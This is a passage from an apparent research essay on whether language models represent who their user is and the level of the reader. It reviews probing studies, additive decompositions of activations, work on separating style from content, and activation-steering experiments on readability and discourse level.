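The probes' average AUROC was at least 0.99 for the three larger models and 0.92 for OLMo. The researchers also applied the same probes to users who gave only a name, a job or a preference. For Magistral, the gender probe separated typically male from typically female first names with an AUROC of 0.989. When users mentioned their jobs, the gender scores rank-correlated with the share of women in each occupation at 0.866 for Qwen, 0.823 for GPT-OSS and 0.785 for Magistral. The class scores correlated less strongly with wages, at 0.701 for GPT-OSS, 0.430 for Magistral and 0.396 for Qwen.

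These results are more convincing than TalkTuner's accuracies, because the probes learned from explicit statements and still worked on cues those statements didn't contain. It is less clear that the probes detect a representation of the *user*. The word "nurse" has feminine associations whoever the nurse is, and even older word vectors contain such associations. The training prompts taught the probes to distinguish attributes stated about the user from those stated about a neighbour, but the job prompts mentioned only the user's own job. Comparing "I'm a nurse" with "my neighbour is a nurse" would help settle this.

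OLMo's training data are public, so the researchers could look there for the source of the associations. They sampled passages about occupations and found that the share of women in them correlated at 0.795 with the gender scores. Associations with education could arise in a similar way, so that a model takes a question about eigenvalues as evidence of an educated user.

### Novices and experts in Python

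A small project inspired by TalkTuner came closer to the kind of knowledge that matters for discourse level. The experimenter had ChatGPT write 400 prompts about 50 Python tasks, such as fixing a loop that misses an element. No prompt could state the user's experience. Each task had both novice and expert prompts, so the task itself could not reveal the label, which is an advantage over TalkTuner's design. Linear probes on Gemma-2-9B then classified users as novices or experts, with a best reported test accuracy of 0.883, at layer 16.

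The probe had probably learned some superficial cues. It classified bare punctuation as the work of an expert with complete confidence. The experimenter suspected that the probe relied on prompt length or on common words in ChatGPT's prompts, partly because probes on the earliest layers also did well. At layer 20, the experimenter compared the expert direction with directions from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many features, few of them active at once. The closest match was a feature for chemical and material processes, which has little to do with Python.

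The probe also failed in conversations with more than one turn. After a follow-up message, its classification could jump from novice to expert with full confidence. But when the experimenter sent four messages of increasing expertise and asked the model to rate the user after each, it answered "novice" every time. The probe's output and the model's own ratings evidently reflected different things.

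In the steering test, an opening message presented the user as a novice. The user then asked for help with either of two ways to speed up matrix multiplication: tiling, which is simpler, or vectorised memory access, which is harder. The experimenter steered the model towards "expert" at strengths from 10 to 310. The answers became shorter, and one mentioned Strassen's algorithm, a faster but more complex method that the unsteered answer left out. But the model never chose the harder option, and even at the highest strength it recommended tiling as "a bit more approachable for beginners".

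Despite this failure, the model may still have a usable representation of expertise. The experimenter trained the probe on the base version of Gemma but steered the chat-tuned version. A probe that responds to punctuation instead of expertise may also point in the wrong direction. The opening message remained in the conversation too, so the model could still attend to the evidence that the user was a novice.

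### Editing one cue at a time

The Python project did not establish which cues in a message reveal the user's level. *What gives you away*, a LessWrong post, changed one cue at a time and measured how far a TalkTuner-style probe's score moved. It used 48 neutral messages about everyday topics, such as cooking and travel, to produce 520 message pairs. The main model was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

Grammatical complexity was the strongest stylistic cue for education. Its z-score, which compares the movement with that from random edits, was 7.2, slightly above the 6.8 for explicit disclosure. Typos, lower-case writing and missing punctuation tended to lower the estimated education. Expanding contractions, so that "I'm" became "I am", had almost no effect. This is mildly encouraging because it suggests that the probe doesn't treat every sign of formality as a sign of education. But its response to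 grammar could mean that it partly measures how complex the text is, like the difficulty probes that researchers train on finished texts.

The author repeated the experiment on three larger models from the Gemma, Llama and OLMo families, retraining the probes for each. The pattern across cues and attributes closely matched the original model's, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.92. But the author trained all the probes on the same type of data, so some of this agreement could come from the data rather than the models.

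The author traced an edit's effect by running both versions of a message through the model and copying activations from one run into the other, one layer at a time, at the tokens the two messages shared. These tokens are identical in both messages, so their activations can differ only if attention has brought in information from the edited words. If copying the activations at a given layer removes much of the difference in the probe's score, that information has reached the shared tokens by that layer.

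In early layers, the information stayed near the edited words. It then spread to the shared tokens and finally to the last token, which the probe reads. The typical crossing point was around layer 16 for emojis and explicit disclosure, and around layer 6 for contractions. This shows that the model gathers cues about the user at the last token, where it begins its answer. It doesn't show that the answer depends on those cues, because the experiment traced the effect of the edits only as far as the probe's score.

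The scores are also more reliable for measuring change than as absolute values. A neutral message received a 94 percent probability that the user was male, and "as a mum of three" lowered this only to about 50 percent. A commenter suggested that the default might come from the probe rather than the model, since training sets the probe's constant as well as its direction. When the author asked the model directly after a neutral message, its answer was "male" 78 percent of the time, so the bias may come partly from both. A reading of "college" after one neutral question could likewise reflect the probe, the model or both.

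### Who the user is and how to write for them

Changing a model's representation of the user can change what it recommends. In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) asked five models for film recommendations in pairs of conversations that differed only in implicit cues, such as a mention of playground games. Cues that suggested a child shifted the recommendations of all five models. The shift tended to be larger when the activations differed more between the two conversations, with correlations of up to 0.80 for the child cues. Removing the corresponding activation direction could suppress the shift, although this depended on the model and the attribute. Each answer was just a list of titles and years, so the experiment couldn't detect a change in discourse level.

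The table separates the evidence in these studies accordingly.

| Work | Who the user is | How to write for that user |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Probes on imaginary and real users | Steered explanations |
| Neplenbroek and colleagues | Probes on stated and stereotyped identities | Not tested |
| Bouchaud and Ramaciotti | Probes on names, jobs and preferences | Not tested |
| Python project | Probes on novice and expert prompts | Steering altered length and detail |
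| *What gives you away* | Shifts in probe scores after edits | One steered answer, for gender |
| Holmov and colleagues | Probes, and steered answers about the user | Not tested for level |
| Yan and colleagues | Activation differences linked to recommendations | Not tested |

Even steering experiments often test only what the model infers. When Bouchaud and Ramaciotti steered along their race direction, the model changed its guess about whether the user's parents came from France or Nigeria. Holmov and colleagues compressed the activations of Llama-3.1-8B into a vector of 128 numbers, trained to carry information about the user. Steering with this vector flipped 78 percent of the model's multiple-choice answers about the targeted attribute, compared with 21 percent for steering with the raw activations. Steering with the vector also flipped 37 percent of the answers about other attributes,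 so even a direction designed to represent one fact about the user tends to change what the model infers about others.

TalkTuner offers some of the best evidence that a model can act on a mistaken representation of its user, which is close to Harding's condition of misrepresentation. The dashboard showed one man as a woman, and the chatbot suggested dresses to him. Chen and colleagues saw several such cases, in which the probe's output misdescribed the user but matched how the chatbot was treating them.

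Another of their examples suggests that the reading and control probes capture different mixtures of information about the user and about writing style. When they steered towards a higher social class with the reading probe, the chatbot recommended luxury cars but kept its usual greeting. With the control probe, it also became more formal and opened with "Good day to you, sir/madam". The control direction may partly be an instruction about how to write. This is only one example, but it fits where they trained the two probes.

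The biologist with a five-year-old would provide a cleaner test. Her message could use technical language about condensation and then ask for an explanation her child would understand. At the end of that message, a probe for the user's education should still predict "college", while a probe for the level of the coming answer should predict "child". None of these studies reports such a comparison for education. The controls used by Bouchaud and Ramaciotti would make the intended reader harder to detect here, because they train a probe to ignore everyone except the user.

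Without a test like this, TalkTuner's perfect score on 30 questions has at least two explanations. The control direction might set the level of an answer on any subject. Or it might represent an uneducated or very young user, and the model might then simplify biology with one learned routine and economics with another. In both cases, the same change to the activations would make the model describe DNA as a special book and explain supply and demand with a story about toys.

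## Whether level can be separated from subject matter

To tell whether TalkTuner's steering worked through one direction for level or through separate routines, we need an exact definition of "separable" and comparisons that change the audience but keep the subject the same.

### The additive model

Suppose an experimenter has a model define many terms for several audiences and records one activation vector for each combination. Each vector is then the sum of four parts:

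activation = average + effect of term + effect of audience + interaction

The effect of "rain" is the mean of the rain vectors minus the average of all the vectors, and the effect of "child" is the mean of the vectors for children minus that same average. The interaction is whatever remains of a vector after subtracting the average and both effects, such as something that appears only when the model defines rain for a child.

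Level is separable from subject matter, in this additive sense, if the interactions are zero. Changing the reader from a child to a scientist then adds the same vector for every term. Measured interactions will rarely be exactly zero, so in practice separability depends on how large they are compared with the effect of audience.

This is a stricter requirement than having a working probe. Real activation vectors contain thousands of numbers, but an invented example with two numbers, x and y, shows the difference.

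| Definition | Activation (x, y) | Probe score, x + 2.5y |
|---|---|---|
| Rain, for a child | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Rain, for a scientist | (1, 2) | 6 |
| Enzyme, for a child | (4, 0) | 4 |
| Enzyme, for a scientist | (6, 0) | 6 |

A linear probe that labels scores above 5 as "scientist" labels all four definitions correctly. But the shift from child to scientist is (0, 2) for rain and (2, 0) for enzyme. These shifts are at right angles, so no shared direction turns the child's version of each term into the scientist's. Adding the average shift, (1, 1), to the child's rain gives (2, 1), which scores 4.5, so the probe still labels it "child".

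Steering with the wrong shift can produce a high score while moving a definition further from its target. Adding rain's shift to the child's definition of "enzyme" gives (4, 2), which is further from the scientist's definition than the child's was. Yet (4, 2) scores 9, well above the 6 for the scientist's definition.

In the additive case, the scientist's enzyme would be at (4, 2) instead of (6, 0). Both terms would shift by (0, 2), the interactions would vanish, and a probe could work without x.

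In the original example, the effect of audience is (0.5, 0.5) for the scientist and (−0.5, −0.5) for the child. The interactions are (0.5, −0.5) or (−0.5, 0.5), so they are exactly as large. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) measures departures from additivity with a common summary, the interaction's share of all the variation between combinations. Here that share is only about 10 percent because the two defined terms differ so much, which would make the interactions look minor. For discourse level, it makes more sense to compare the interaction with the effect of audience.

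### Testing on new terms

Two tests from neuroscience can detect the problem in the example. Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, applied both to language models:

- **Cross-condition generalisation:** Train a probe under some conditions and test it under others. A probe trained only on rain would learn to use y, and would then label both versions of enzyme "child". In the additive case it would get both right.
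- **Parallelism:** Measure how closely the shifts line up. The cosine similarity between the shifts for rain and enzyme is 0 in the original example and 1 in the additive case.

Zeng and Wang's models played a game in which they learned responses to nonsense words such as "baf" and "zir". Sometimes the correct responses to all the words reversed without warning. Some models inferred from a single mistake that everything had reversed. When this happened, their activations showed more of the abstract geometry that the two tests measure. Training the higher layers to have this geometry made such inferences 2.7 times as common, which suggests that the geometry affects behaviour, at least in this game.

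Testing on new terms is essential because a linear probe can fit arbitrary labels if it has enough dimensions to work with. In Llama 3 8B, where each vector has 4,096 numbers, a probe can fit any labels for 4,097 points unless they all lie in one hyperplane. It could therefore separate the child's and scientist's versions of 2,048 terms even if the difference between the versions pointed in an unrelated direction for each term.

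### Interactions in real models

Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, fitted the same four-part model to activations, with words in place of terms and grammatical classes in place of audiences. They took words that occur as both nouns and verbs, such as "walk", from ordinary English text and ran the text through six language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. They repeated the analysis for nouns that occur as both subjects and objects. The table shows each part's share of the variation, as a range across the six models, excluding variation due to the surrounding text.

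| Part | Noun or verb | Subject or object |
|---|---|---|
| Word | 0.657–0.846 | 0.828–0.904 |
| Shared class effect | 0.039–0.078 | 0.050–0.098 |
| Interaction | 0.096–0.245 | 0.045–0.094 |

When Houghton and colleagues removed the noun-verb direction shared across words from the largest Pythia model they used, separate probes for each word could still distinguish its noun uses from its verb uses 94 percent of the time. Turning a noun into a verb evidently changes the activations in a way that depends heavily on the word. So a property can be easy to read from activations even after its shared direction is removed.

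The shared class direction was also nearly at right angles to the differences between words, and removing it left more than 99 percent of those differences intact. Class and word still interacted, however, so finding a level direction at right angles to subject matter would not show that level and subject matter combine additively.

A modest interaction between term and audience would be weak evidence for routines tied to particular topics. Houghton and colleagues trained small networks on artificial languages, and the nonlinear networks often developed a small interaction between word and class even when the language combined them additively.

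Noise can also look like interaction, because it differs from one combination to the next. To guard against this, Houghton and colleagues split the occurrences of each word into two halves, estimated the interaction separately in each half, and counted only what the two estimates shared. A study of definitions would need to do the same, using several prompts for each combination of term and audience.

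Research on programming is a more encouraging precedent. *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations* (Christensen, Ray and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a model's state before it writes a program is roughly a sum of contributions from what the program computes, the programming language, and the strategy, such as recursion or iteration. If so, changing "add the digits" to "multiply the digits" should change the state in the same way in every language.

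One study tested whether language models represent a program's function separately from its programming language. The researchers used prompts for other languages to estimate the change in a model's internal state associated with a function, then added that change to the model's state for a new language while blocking access to the original description. The resulting program had to pass six unit tests. In the three strongest of the 26 models screened, edits from other languages generally recovered most of the effect of edits from the same language. Edits for function and language also worked together when the prompt specified neither. The same interventions failed on Pythia, an older model with little training on code.

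A shared level representation predicts this kind of result for definitions, with terms in place of functions and audiences in place of programming languages. Even for code, the sum was only approximate. When the researchers took the shift towards iteration from Haskell and applied it to Java, the model wrote valid Java in a style that resembled Haskell. They suggest adding an interaction term to correct for the combination of strategy and language.

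### When the subject gives away the style

Part of the difficulty with ordinary text is that some subjects rarely appear at some levels. Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Style or Content?*, devised a measure of this problem and tested its effects using parallel translations of the Bible. The translations express the same passages in different styles, so the researchers could choose how much content the styles had in common. Their measure of overlap is

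α = 1 − I(C; S) / H(S)

Here C is the passage, S is the translation, H(S) is the uncertainty about the translation, and I(C; S) is the amount by which knowing the passage reduces that uncertainty. α is 0 if each passage appears in only one translation, because the passage then identifies the translation, and 1 if every passage appears equally often in every translation, because the passage then gives no information about the translation.

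In an intermediate case, two translations have ten passages each and share four of them. Eight of the 20 texts come from shared passages, and for these, knowing the passage leaves one bit of uncertainty about the translation. For the other 12, it leaves none. The average remaining uncertainty is 8/20 = 0.4 bits out of an initial 1 bit, so α is 0.4.

The same formula applies to terms and audiences. Benzon had ChatGPT define ten terms for a five-year-old but only five of them for a biologist. For those 15 definitions, α is about 0.73. Rain was defined only for the five-year-old, so a classifier could correctly label any definition of it "child" without looking at how it was written.

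Liu and colleagues trained classifiers to identify the translation at one level of overlap and tested them at others. Guessing between two translations would be right half the time. The table shows the classifiers' accuracy in percent.

| Overlap in training | Tested at α = 0 | Tested at α = 0.4 | Tested at α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0 | 94.9 | 63.8 | 55.3 |
| α = 0.4 | 84.2 | 91.5 | 75.5 |
| α = 1 | 87.4 | 88.6 | 86.7 |

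The classifier trained without shared passages scores highest when the test has the same flaw as its training data, where content predicts style. Its accuracy falls from 94.9 percent to 55.3 percent when content no longer predicts style. The classifier trained on fully shared passages is about equally accurate across the tests.

The researchers also tried to match a passage in one translation to the same passage in another, using only the classifier's internal vectors. This worked more than 70 percent of the time for classifiers trained at α = 0 but less than 10 percent of the time for those trained at α = 1, so the classifiers discarded content when it wasn't useful for classification.

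This finding is about what classifiers learn to use. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned all the parameters of RoBERTa-large, a model that encodes text but isn't designed to write it. Before fine-tuning had much effect, the passages could be identified well from the model's vectors regardless of overlap, so the training seems to have created the separation. The experiment doesn't show whether a model that writes definitions already separates level from subject.

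It does show that probes for level should use the same terms for every audience. The researchers note that α treats two passages as either identical or different and ignores how similar they are. A probe could therefore still use the terms as a shortcut if children got definitions of "puddle" and "cloud" and scientists got definitions of "runoff" and "aerosol", even if a few terms appeared in both sets.

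Full overlap doesn't guarantee a shared direction either. The invented example with rain and enzyme has an α of 1 because both terms appear for both audiences, yet their shifts have nothing in common. A good experiment needs matched terms in training and new terms in testing.

### Audience, tone and sentiment

The closest published study to such an experiment is about good and bad news. In *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write short texts about 221 everyday events, each with a positive and a negative outcome. GPT-4o wrote eight versions of each outcome, one in each of four tones (formal, casual, enthusiastic and restrained) and one for each of four audiences (specialists, the general public, children and peers), for a total of 3,536 texts.

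In one event, a restaurant changes its reservation times and communicates the change poorly to customers. In the specialist version, the restaurant "altered the reservation time" and inconvenienced "patrons". In the child's version, it "changed the time for tables" and people had to wait longer. One person checked 40 pairs of texts without seeing the audience labels and judged that all of them matched the intended audiences and preserved the event and outcome.

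Du and colleagues ran the texts through Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B. For each event and each tone or audience, they subtracted the activations for the negative text from those for the positive one. What this subtraction removes is important. *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*, another paper from 2026, extends the additive model to three variables, and its three-variable decomposition shows what happens here:

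activation = average + event + audience + sentiment + interactions

The positive and negative texts have the same event and audience, so subtracting one from the other cancels the average, the effects of event and audience, and the interaction between those two. Only the effect of sentiment and its interactions remain. A shared representation of level would produce an effect of audience, so the subtraction removes the effect most relevant to discourse level. The geometry that Du and colleagues found concerns how audience changes the representation of sentiment and is not evidence about definitions.

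Averaging the differences gave a shared sentiment direction. For new events, differences averaged over all four tones, or over all four audiences, had a median cosine similarity of 0.953 to 0.975 with that direction. But the direction accounted for only 17 to 30 percent of the squared length of a typical individual difference. The averages align more closely with it because averaging cancels much of what is peculiar to one event or one audience.

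Next, they removed the shared direction. For each audience, they averaged what remained over the training events, then used these averages to classify the remainders from new events. This worked better than with shuffled labels, and the same was true for tone. So the change from bad news to good news looks somewhat different inside the model when the text is for a child.

Four averages, once centred, can differ in at most three dimensions. Two dimensions captured 90 to 95 percent of the variation among them, compared with 67 percent if all three had mattered equally. The dimensions for audience also differed from those for tone. When the researchers estimated the dimensions again from separate events, the audience estimates matched each other better than they matched the tone estimates. Audience was evidently not just another name for formality in these texts, although this finding applies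 only to its effect on sentiment.

As a further check, the researchers erased the three audience dimensions from the stored differences for new events. Measures of how clearly the audiences differed fell to 54 to 64 percent of their original values. Erasing three random dimensions had no measurable effect, as expected when there are thousands to choose from. A better control erased dimensions estimated from shuffled audience labels, which left the measures at about 99 percent of their original values. The information about audience was therefore concentrated in the three dimensions the researchers had identified. This test can't show whether the model uses that information, because the researchers erased it from saved vectors rather than from a model as it wrote.

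### Steering with tone and audience

For the steering experiments, Du and colleagues calculated a different kind of vector that is more relevant to discourse level. To get the vector for "formal", they took the activation for each formal text, subtracted the average activation over all four tones for the same event and outcome, and averaged the results over the training events. This is the effect of tone from the additive model. They then removed any component along the sentiment direction and scaled the vector to a length of 1.

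While Llama wrote a sentence in one tone, they added the vector for another tone at layer 20:

new activation = old activation + 50 × RMS × tone vector

RMS is the root mean square of the numbers in the original activation. For a vector of 4,096 numbers, the RMS equals the vector's length divided by 64, so the added vector was about 78 percent as long as the activation, which is a large change.

Each steered sentence was compared with four alternatives: no steering, a random direction, a wrong tone and the opposite tone. GPT-4o judged that the steered sentence matched the target tone better in 564 of 608 comparisons, or 92.8 percent. Claude Sonnet 5's judgments gave nearly the same result. In 150 of the 152 steered sentences, the outcome was still the one the prompt had requested, whether positive or negative.

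The formal direction also worked on text written by a person. It correctly ranked 18 of 20 pairs, each made up of a formal and a casual version of a sentence about new events. Random directions ranked about 10 correctly on average.

The test of audience steering was much smaller. The researchers steered Llama from specialist towards child-friendly writing on 20 prompts about new events, and Claude Sonnet 5 judged the results.

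| Comparison | First version judged more child-friendly |
|---|---|
| Child direction or no steering | 18 of 20 |
| Child direction or random direction | 19 of 20 |
| Random direction or no steering | 12 of 20 |

All 20 steered texts kept the requested outcome, but five had flaws in their surface form. Random steering produced such flaws in four texts, so the strength of the steering may have caused most of them.

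We would expect these results if one direction adjusted level across many everyday events. But this test lacked the wrong-target control that the tone experiment had, so a push towards casual writing, or just towards shorter words, might have scored just as well. The researchers also steered only towards simplicity, and the events needed little specialist knowledge. A vector that leads the model to replace "patrons" with "people" might not help it simplify a technical term like "enzyme".

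The same 3,536 texts could provide a more direct test. Averaging the positive and negative versions, instead of subtracting them, would preserve the effect of audience. An experimenter could then check whether the shift from specialist to child is parallel across all 221 events, and measure how large the interaction between audience and event is.

### An attempt to split headlines into content and style

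A different approach is to train a system to divide a text's vector into two parts, one for content and one for style. Wibisono and Wang (2026) wanted to do this in *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments* to find out which changes in wording affect an outcome. For example, a university might want to know how to make a course description more attractive without changing what the course teaches.

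Their system has to meet three requirements. Texts with the same content should have similar content parts, texts with the same style should have similar style parts, and the two parts together should be enough to reconstruct the original vector. Wibisono and Wang proved that the separation is exact if a system meets all three requirements perfectly and content and style vary independently.

Separating style from content worked well on simple artificial reviews such as "This pumpkin is fabulous and glorious". The content part revealed whether the item was food or drink with perfect accuracy but was nearly useless for telling positive adjectives from negative ones. The reverse was true of the style part.

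The next test used 20,000 real news headlines. Llama 3.1 8B rewrote each headline twice to show the system what "same content" and "same style" meant. One version kept the content and changed the style, and the other kept the style and changed the content to something about a university.

The system could reconstruct the headlines' vectors, but its style part mostly captured their grammatical structure. In one test, Wibisono and Wang combined the content of a headline about West Australians and their lettuce with the style of one that began "How to invest in sustainable food". The result, "How to farm in Australian wildlife: Sexy New Zealand", kept the grammar of the second headline but didn't mention lettuce.

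The instructions explain much of this failure. The prompt for "same style" instructed Llama to preserve the grammatical structure, so the system learned to treat that structure as style. Wibisono and Wang give the same explanation. The result is therefore little evidence about whether the original vectors kept content and style apart. Studies of discourse level can have the same problem. If an experimenter defines "for a child" by short sentences, a system trained on those examples will find a direction for short sentences.

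Wibisono and Wang's theorem assumes that content and style can combine freely. They note that separating the two would be difficult or impossible if, say, all positive reviews were about food and all negative ones about drinks. The assumption may be false for discourse level, because many technical terms have plenty of specialist definitions and almost none for children.

### A simpler definition says different things

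Even perfect data would not settle what counts as content. Wibisono and Wang point out that sentiment could be either style or content. Researchers often treat it as style, but changing "the soup was good" to "the soup was bad" changes what the sentence claims. Wibisono and Wang let the answer depend on the purpose, which is reasonable for a course description because its author knows which facts have to stay.

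Studies of authorship have also had trouble separating style from subject matter. In *One-Shot Style Transfer LLM Log-Probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification*, Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues (2025) describe a study of several measures of style that were supposed to be independent of topic. Many turned out to correlate with it. They regard the separability of style and content as an open question.

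Du and colleagues ran into this problem while writing their texts. They originally planned to include decision-makers as an audience, but GPT-4o kept adding risks, priorities and next steps that weren't part of the event, so they replaced decision-makers with peers. Their rules for specialist texts forbade new measurements, mechanisms and causes, which specialists usually want, and some texts still seemed at risk of including them.

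Level is harder to separate from subject matter in definitions than in reports of an event. A writer can report the same change in a restaurant's schedule to anyone, but a definition has to select its facts to suit the reader, as ChatGPT's did for rain. In programming, unit tests can establish that a Java program and a Haskell program compute the same thing, but no such test exists for whether two definitions of rain have the same content.

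If an experimenter gives both definitions the same facts, the comparison isolates wording, or what August and colleagues call plainness. But choosing suitable facts is part of writing at the right level, so this comparison leaves out part of what the experimenter wanted to study. If the facts differ, their effect on the activations is mixed with the effect of the wording.

A partial solution is to vary facts and wording separately:

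| | Wording for a child | Wording for a specialist |
|---|---|---|
| **Facts for a child** | Rain makes puddles. | Precipitation accumulates in surface depressions. |
| **Facts for a specialist** | Tiny drops in a cloud bump together until they get too heavy and fall. | Cloud droplets coalesce until gravity overcomes the updraught. |

With many terms, this design would show whether the shifts from left to right and from top to bottom are each parallel across subjects. A model could easily have a shared direction for wording but select facts separately for each subject. Two of the four versions are unnatural, though, so the model may represent them as odd text instead of as text for a child or a specialist.

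For some terms, an experimenter couldn't write a definition for every reader. An eigenvalue, for example, is the factor by which a matrix stretches certain vectors. A five-year-old wouldn't understand a definition that mentions a matrix, and describing how a rubber band stretches instead would not define an eigenvalue.

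## Changing the register of an answer by changing activations

Nobody can write a proper definition of "eigenvalue" for a five-year-old, which limits what an experimenter can learn by comparing definitions of the same term written for different readers. To steer a model, the experimenter needs such matched texts only to find a direction in its activations. The experimenter can then add that direction while the model explains something else, and see whether the level of the explanation changes while its subject stays the same.

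### How steering works

An experimenter who wants to steer for level could proceed as follows:

1. Collect pairs of texts about the same subjects, one written for children and one for specialists.
2. Run the model on every text and save its activation vector at a chosen layer, usually at the last token.
3. Average the vectors within each set and subtract: v = mean(specialist) − mean(child).
4. Give the model a new prompt and, at each token it writes, add a multiple of v at that layer: new activation = old activation + αv.

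A positive α should make the answer more technical, and a negative α simpler. As with Lyu and colleagues' pairs of simple and complex expressions, the subtraction should cancel most of the subject matter. If the texts for specialists are also more formal and have longer sentences, those differences should remain.

*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), an early paper on the method, used contrasts as simple as "Love" minus "Hate". Researchers have since steered models for truthfulness, refusal and much else. The effects vary a lot between behaviours and can be counterproductive, according to *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025).

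### What a successful push shows

If adding v to the activations makes answers more technical, then v is sufficient to shift their level, at least at that layer and strength. This doesn't show that the model uses v when someone asks for a specialist's definition, because it could produce the same shift through a different mechanism.

Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, tested whether steering recreates a model's natural state. In one task, Llama had to translate English words into Spanish after seeing ten examples. Some prompts gave the correct translations, and others shuffled them so that they were attached to the wrong words. The researchers built a steering vector from the correct prompts and added it while Llama processed the shuffled ones. They did the same with Qwen and the past tense of verbs.

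As a reference, they copied the final token's activations from the correct run into the shuffled run at the chosen layer and every later layer. The table shows how much each single-layer change favoured the right answer, as a percentage of the reference effect.

| Change at one layer | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vector at its usual strength | 54.4 | 82.4 |
| Steering vector shrunk to the natural difference | 0.7 | 1.7 |
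| Activation copied from the correct run | 1.4 | −1.5 |
| Other directions, as long as the steering vector | 17.5 to 66.5 | −31.6 to 8.5 |

The steering vectors that worked were 77 times as long as the typical difference between the two runs in Qwen, and 26 times as long in Llama. The steering therefore worked without restoring the activation that a correct prompt produces at that layer. The study covers only one task and one layer per model, and the state a correct prompt produces may be spread over several layers or tokens.

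The bottom row shows why control directions matter. A large enough push in any direction may disturb a model, and a disturbed model might write shorter sentences with more common words, which a readability formula would count as simplification. Experimenters therefore compare the steering vector with random vectors of the same length. For Qwen, however, a random vector had an effect of 17.5 percent, while a vector made for a different task did slightly better than the right one, so a random control can be too easy to beat. For discourse level, a harder test would use a direction for something else that affects style, such as politeness. The audience steering by Du and colleagues lacked this kind of control.

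A vector can also control a property that accompanied the intended one in the examples used to extract it. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, built vectors from multiple-choice questions about social norms, in which A meant "taboo", B "normal" and C "expected". They then gave all three answers new letters. The vectors still pushed the model toward the old letters and slightly away from the intended meaning. On another dataset, the vectors' effects mostly followed the meaning. Similarly, a vector extracted from encyclopedia articles to control discourse level could control encyclopedia style instead.

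In the TalkTuner experiments, the probes that best detected an attribute were not the best for steering. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) reports a worse mismatch, in which some directions that detect a concept suppress it when added to the activations.

Shih and colleagues also give an example of more convincing evidence. They trained models to track a position through a series of moves and write down the position after each one. They then altered the activations behind one written position without changing the text. In two versions of the puzzle, the models applied the next move to the altered position 80 and 91 percent of the time, compared with about 2 percent after random edits of the same kind. The edit's effect depended on the move, so the models were computing with the new value.

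The equivalent for discourse level would be an activation change whose effect depends on the subject being defined. It should make a definition of rain mention condensation and a definition of trees mention growth rings. If it adds "utilise" and "subsequently" to both, it may only be changing the vocabulary.

### Steering the reading level

Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, steered the readability of summaries in thirteen models of 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. They made each steering vector from 100 pairs of texts designed to differ mainly in readability, and tested it on chats, news articles and scientific papers. The table shows the average complexity of the smallest Llama model's news summaries, where lower values mean simpler text.

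| Method | Towards simple | Towards complex |
|---|---|---|
| Steering, strength 1 | 4.94 | 6.52 |
| Steering, strength 2 | 5.40 | 6.69 |
| Prompting | 5.00 | 7.19 |

With a neutral prompt and no steering, the average score was 6.00. Steering at strength 1 simplified the summaries about as much as asking for simple language did, but prompting was better at making them complex. Steering towards simplicity at strength 2 made the average worse and doubled the spread, probably because some of the text broke down. Across the study, strong steering led to repetition and invented facts, although steering for readability produced fewer invented facts than steering for sentiment.

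One vector worked on many unfamiliar articles, which is some evidence for a shared representation of level. But a summary takes its content from the article, so the task doesn't require working out what a child or a specialist needs to know. A general preference for common or rare words could produce much of the effect. When Braun and colleagues combined steering with a prompt for complex language, a summary about the US debt limit used "precipitate" and related words four times in two sentences.

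In *VSPO*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made a vector that is closer to discourse level. A stronger model rewrote 200 of Qwen3-4B's answers, once for experts and once for readers with little knowledge. The expert versions used formal notation and skipped routine steps, while the elementary ones used short sentences and explained every operation. The researchers then steered Qwen at several strengths as it answered questions, and trained it on those answers, rewarding both correctness and the target level.

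After this training, the model's expertise score on MMLU-Pro, a test that covers many subjects, rose from 26.3 to 64.3 when the target level was expert and fell to 12.4 when it was elementary. These figures describe retrained models, so they are weak evidence of what the vector could do alone. The steered answers are better evidence. They moved in the intended direction, and the original model assigned them a higher probability than answers obtained by prompting or rewriting.

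This seems to conflict with the finding that effective steering vectors can be unnaturally large. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a steered activation almost surely matches no activation that a prompt could produce. But an exact match is a very strict requirement, and an unusual internal state can evidently still lead to ordinary text.

Steering should be judged by the text the model writes rather than by the steered activations. Luke, in the LessWrong post *Steering Language Models in Multiple Directions Simultaneously*, describes a method that moves activations in whatever direction raises a classifier's scores for the chosen tones. The experimenters measured success by applying a second, similarly trained classifier to the steered activations. When they steered a small Llama model towards "casual" and "expert" together, the average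 probability of those labels rose from 0.14 to 0.79. The method comes close to guaranteeing such a rise, whether or not a reader would notice any difference in the text.

In one of the post's examples, steering made Llama's answer less formal without making it much less technical. When the experimenters steered the model towards casual and concise writing and away from an expert tone, it called the human heart "a pretty amazing organ" but still introduced and explained the term "septum".

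### The last layer and a list of words

One hobbyist found a reading-level vector by comparing 23 English Wikipedia articles with the Simple English Wikipedia articles on the same topics. The ordinary articles averaged grade 13.0 on Flesch–Kincaid and the simple ones 8.7. The hobbyist then asked Qwen3-4B to explain quantum mechanics while steering it with the vector at many strengths. Within the range that worked, steering strength accounted for about 90 percent of the variation in grade. When the hobbyist requested explanations of the sun at grades 6 and 15, the model's answers scored 6.6 and 15.2.

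Seven of the eight models tested responded to some extent, but Llama 3.2 3B showed no overall relationship between strength and grade. These are informal results from very few prompts, and the hobbyist reported no random-vector control. An earlier vector served as an accidental control of a different sort. It came from comparing ordinary text with repetitions of sentences like "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" and was meant to capture tedium, yet its strength accounted for 72 percent of the variation in reading grade. So a direction can change this measure without coming from a contrast in reading level.

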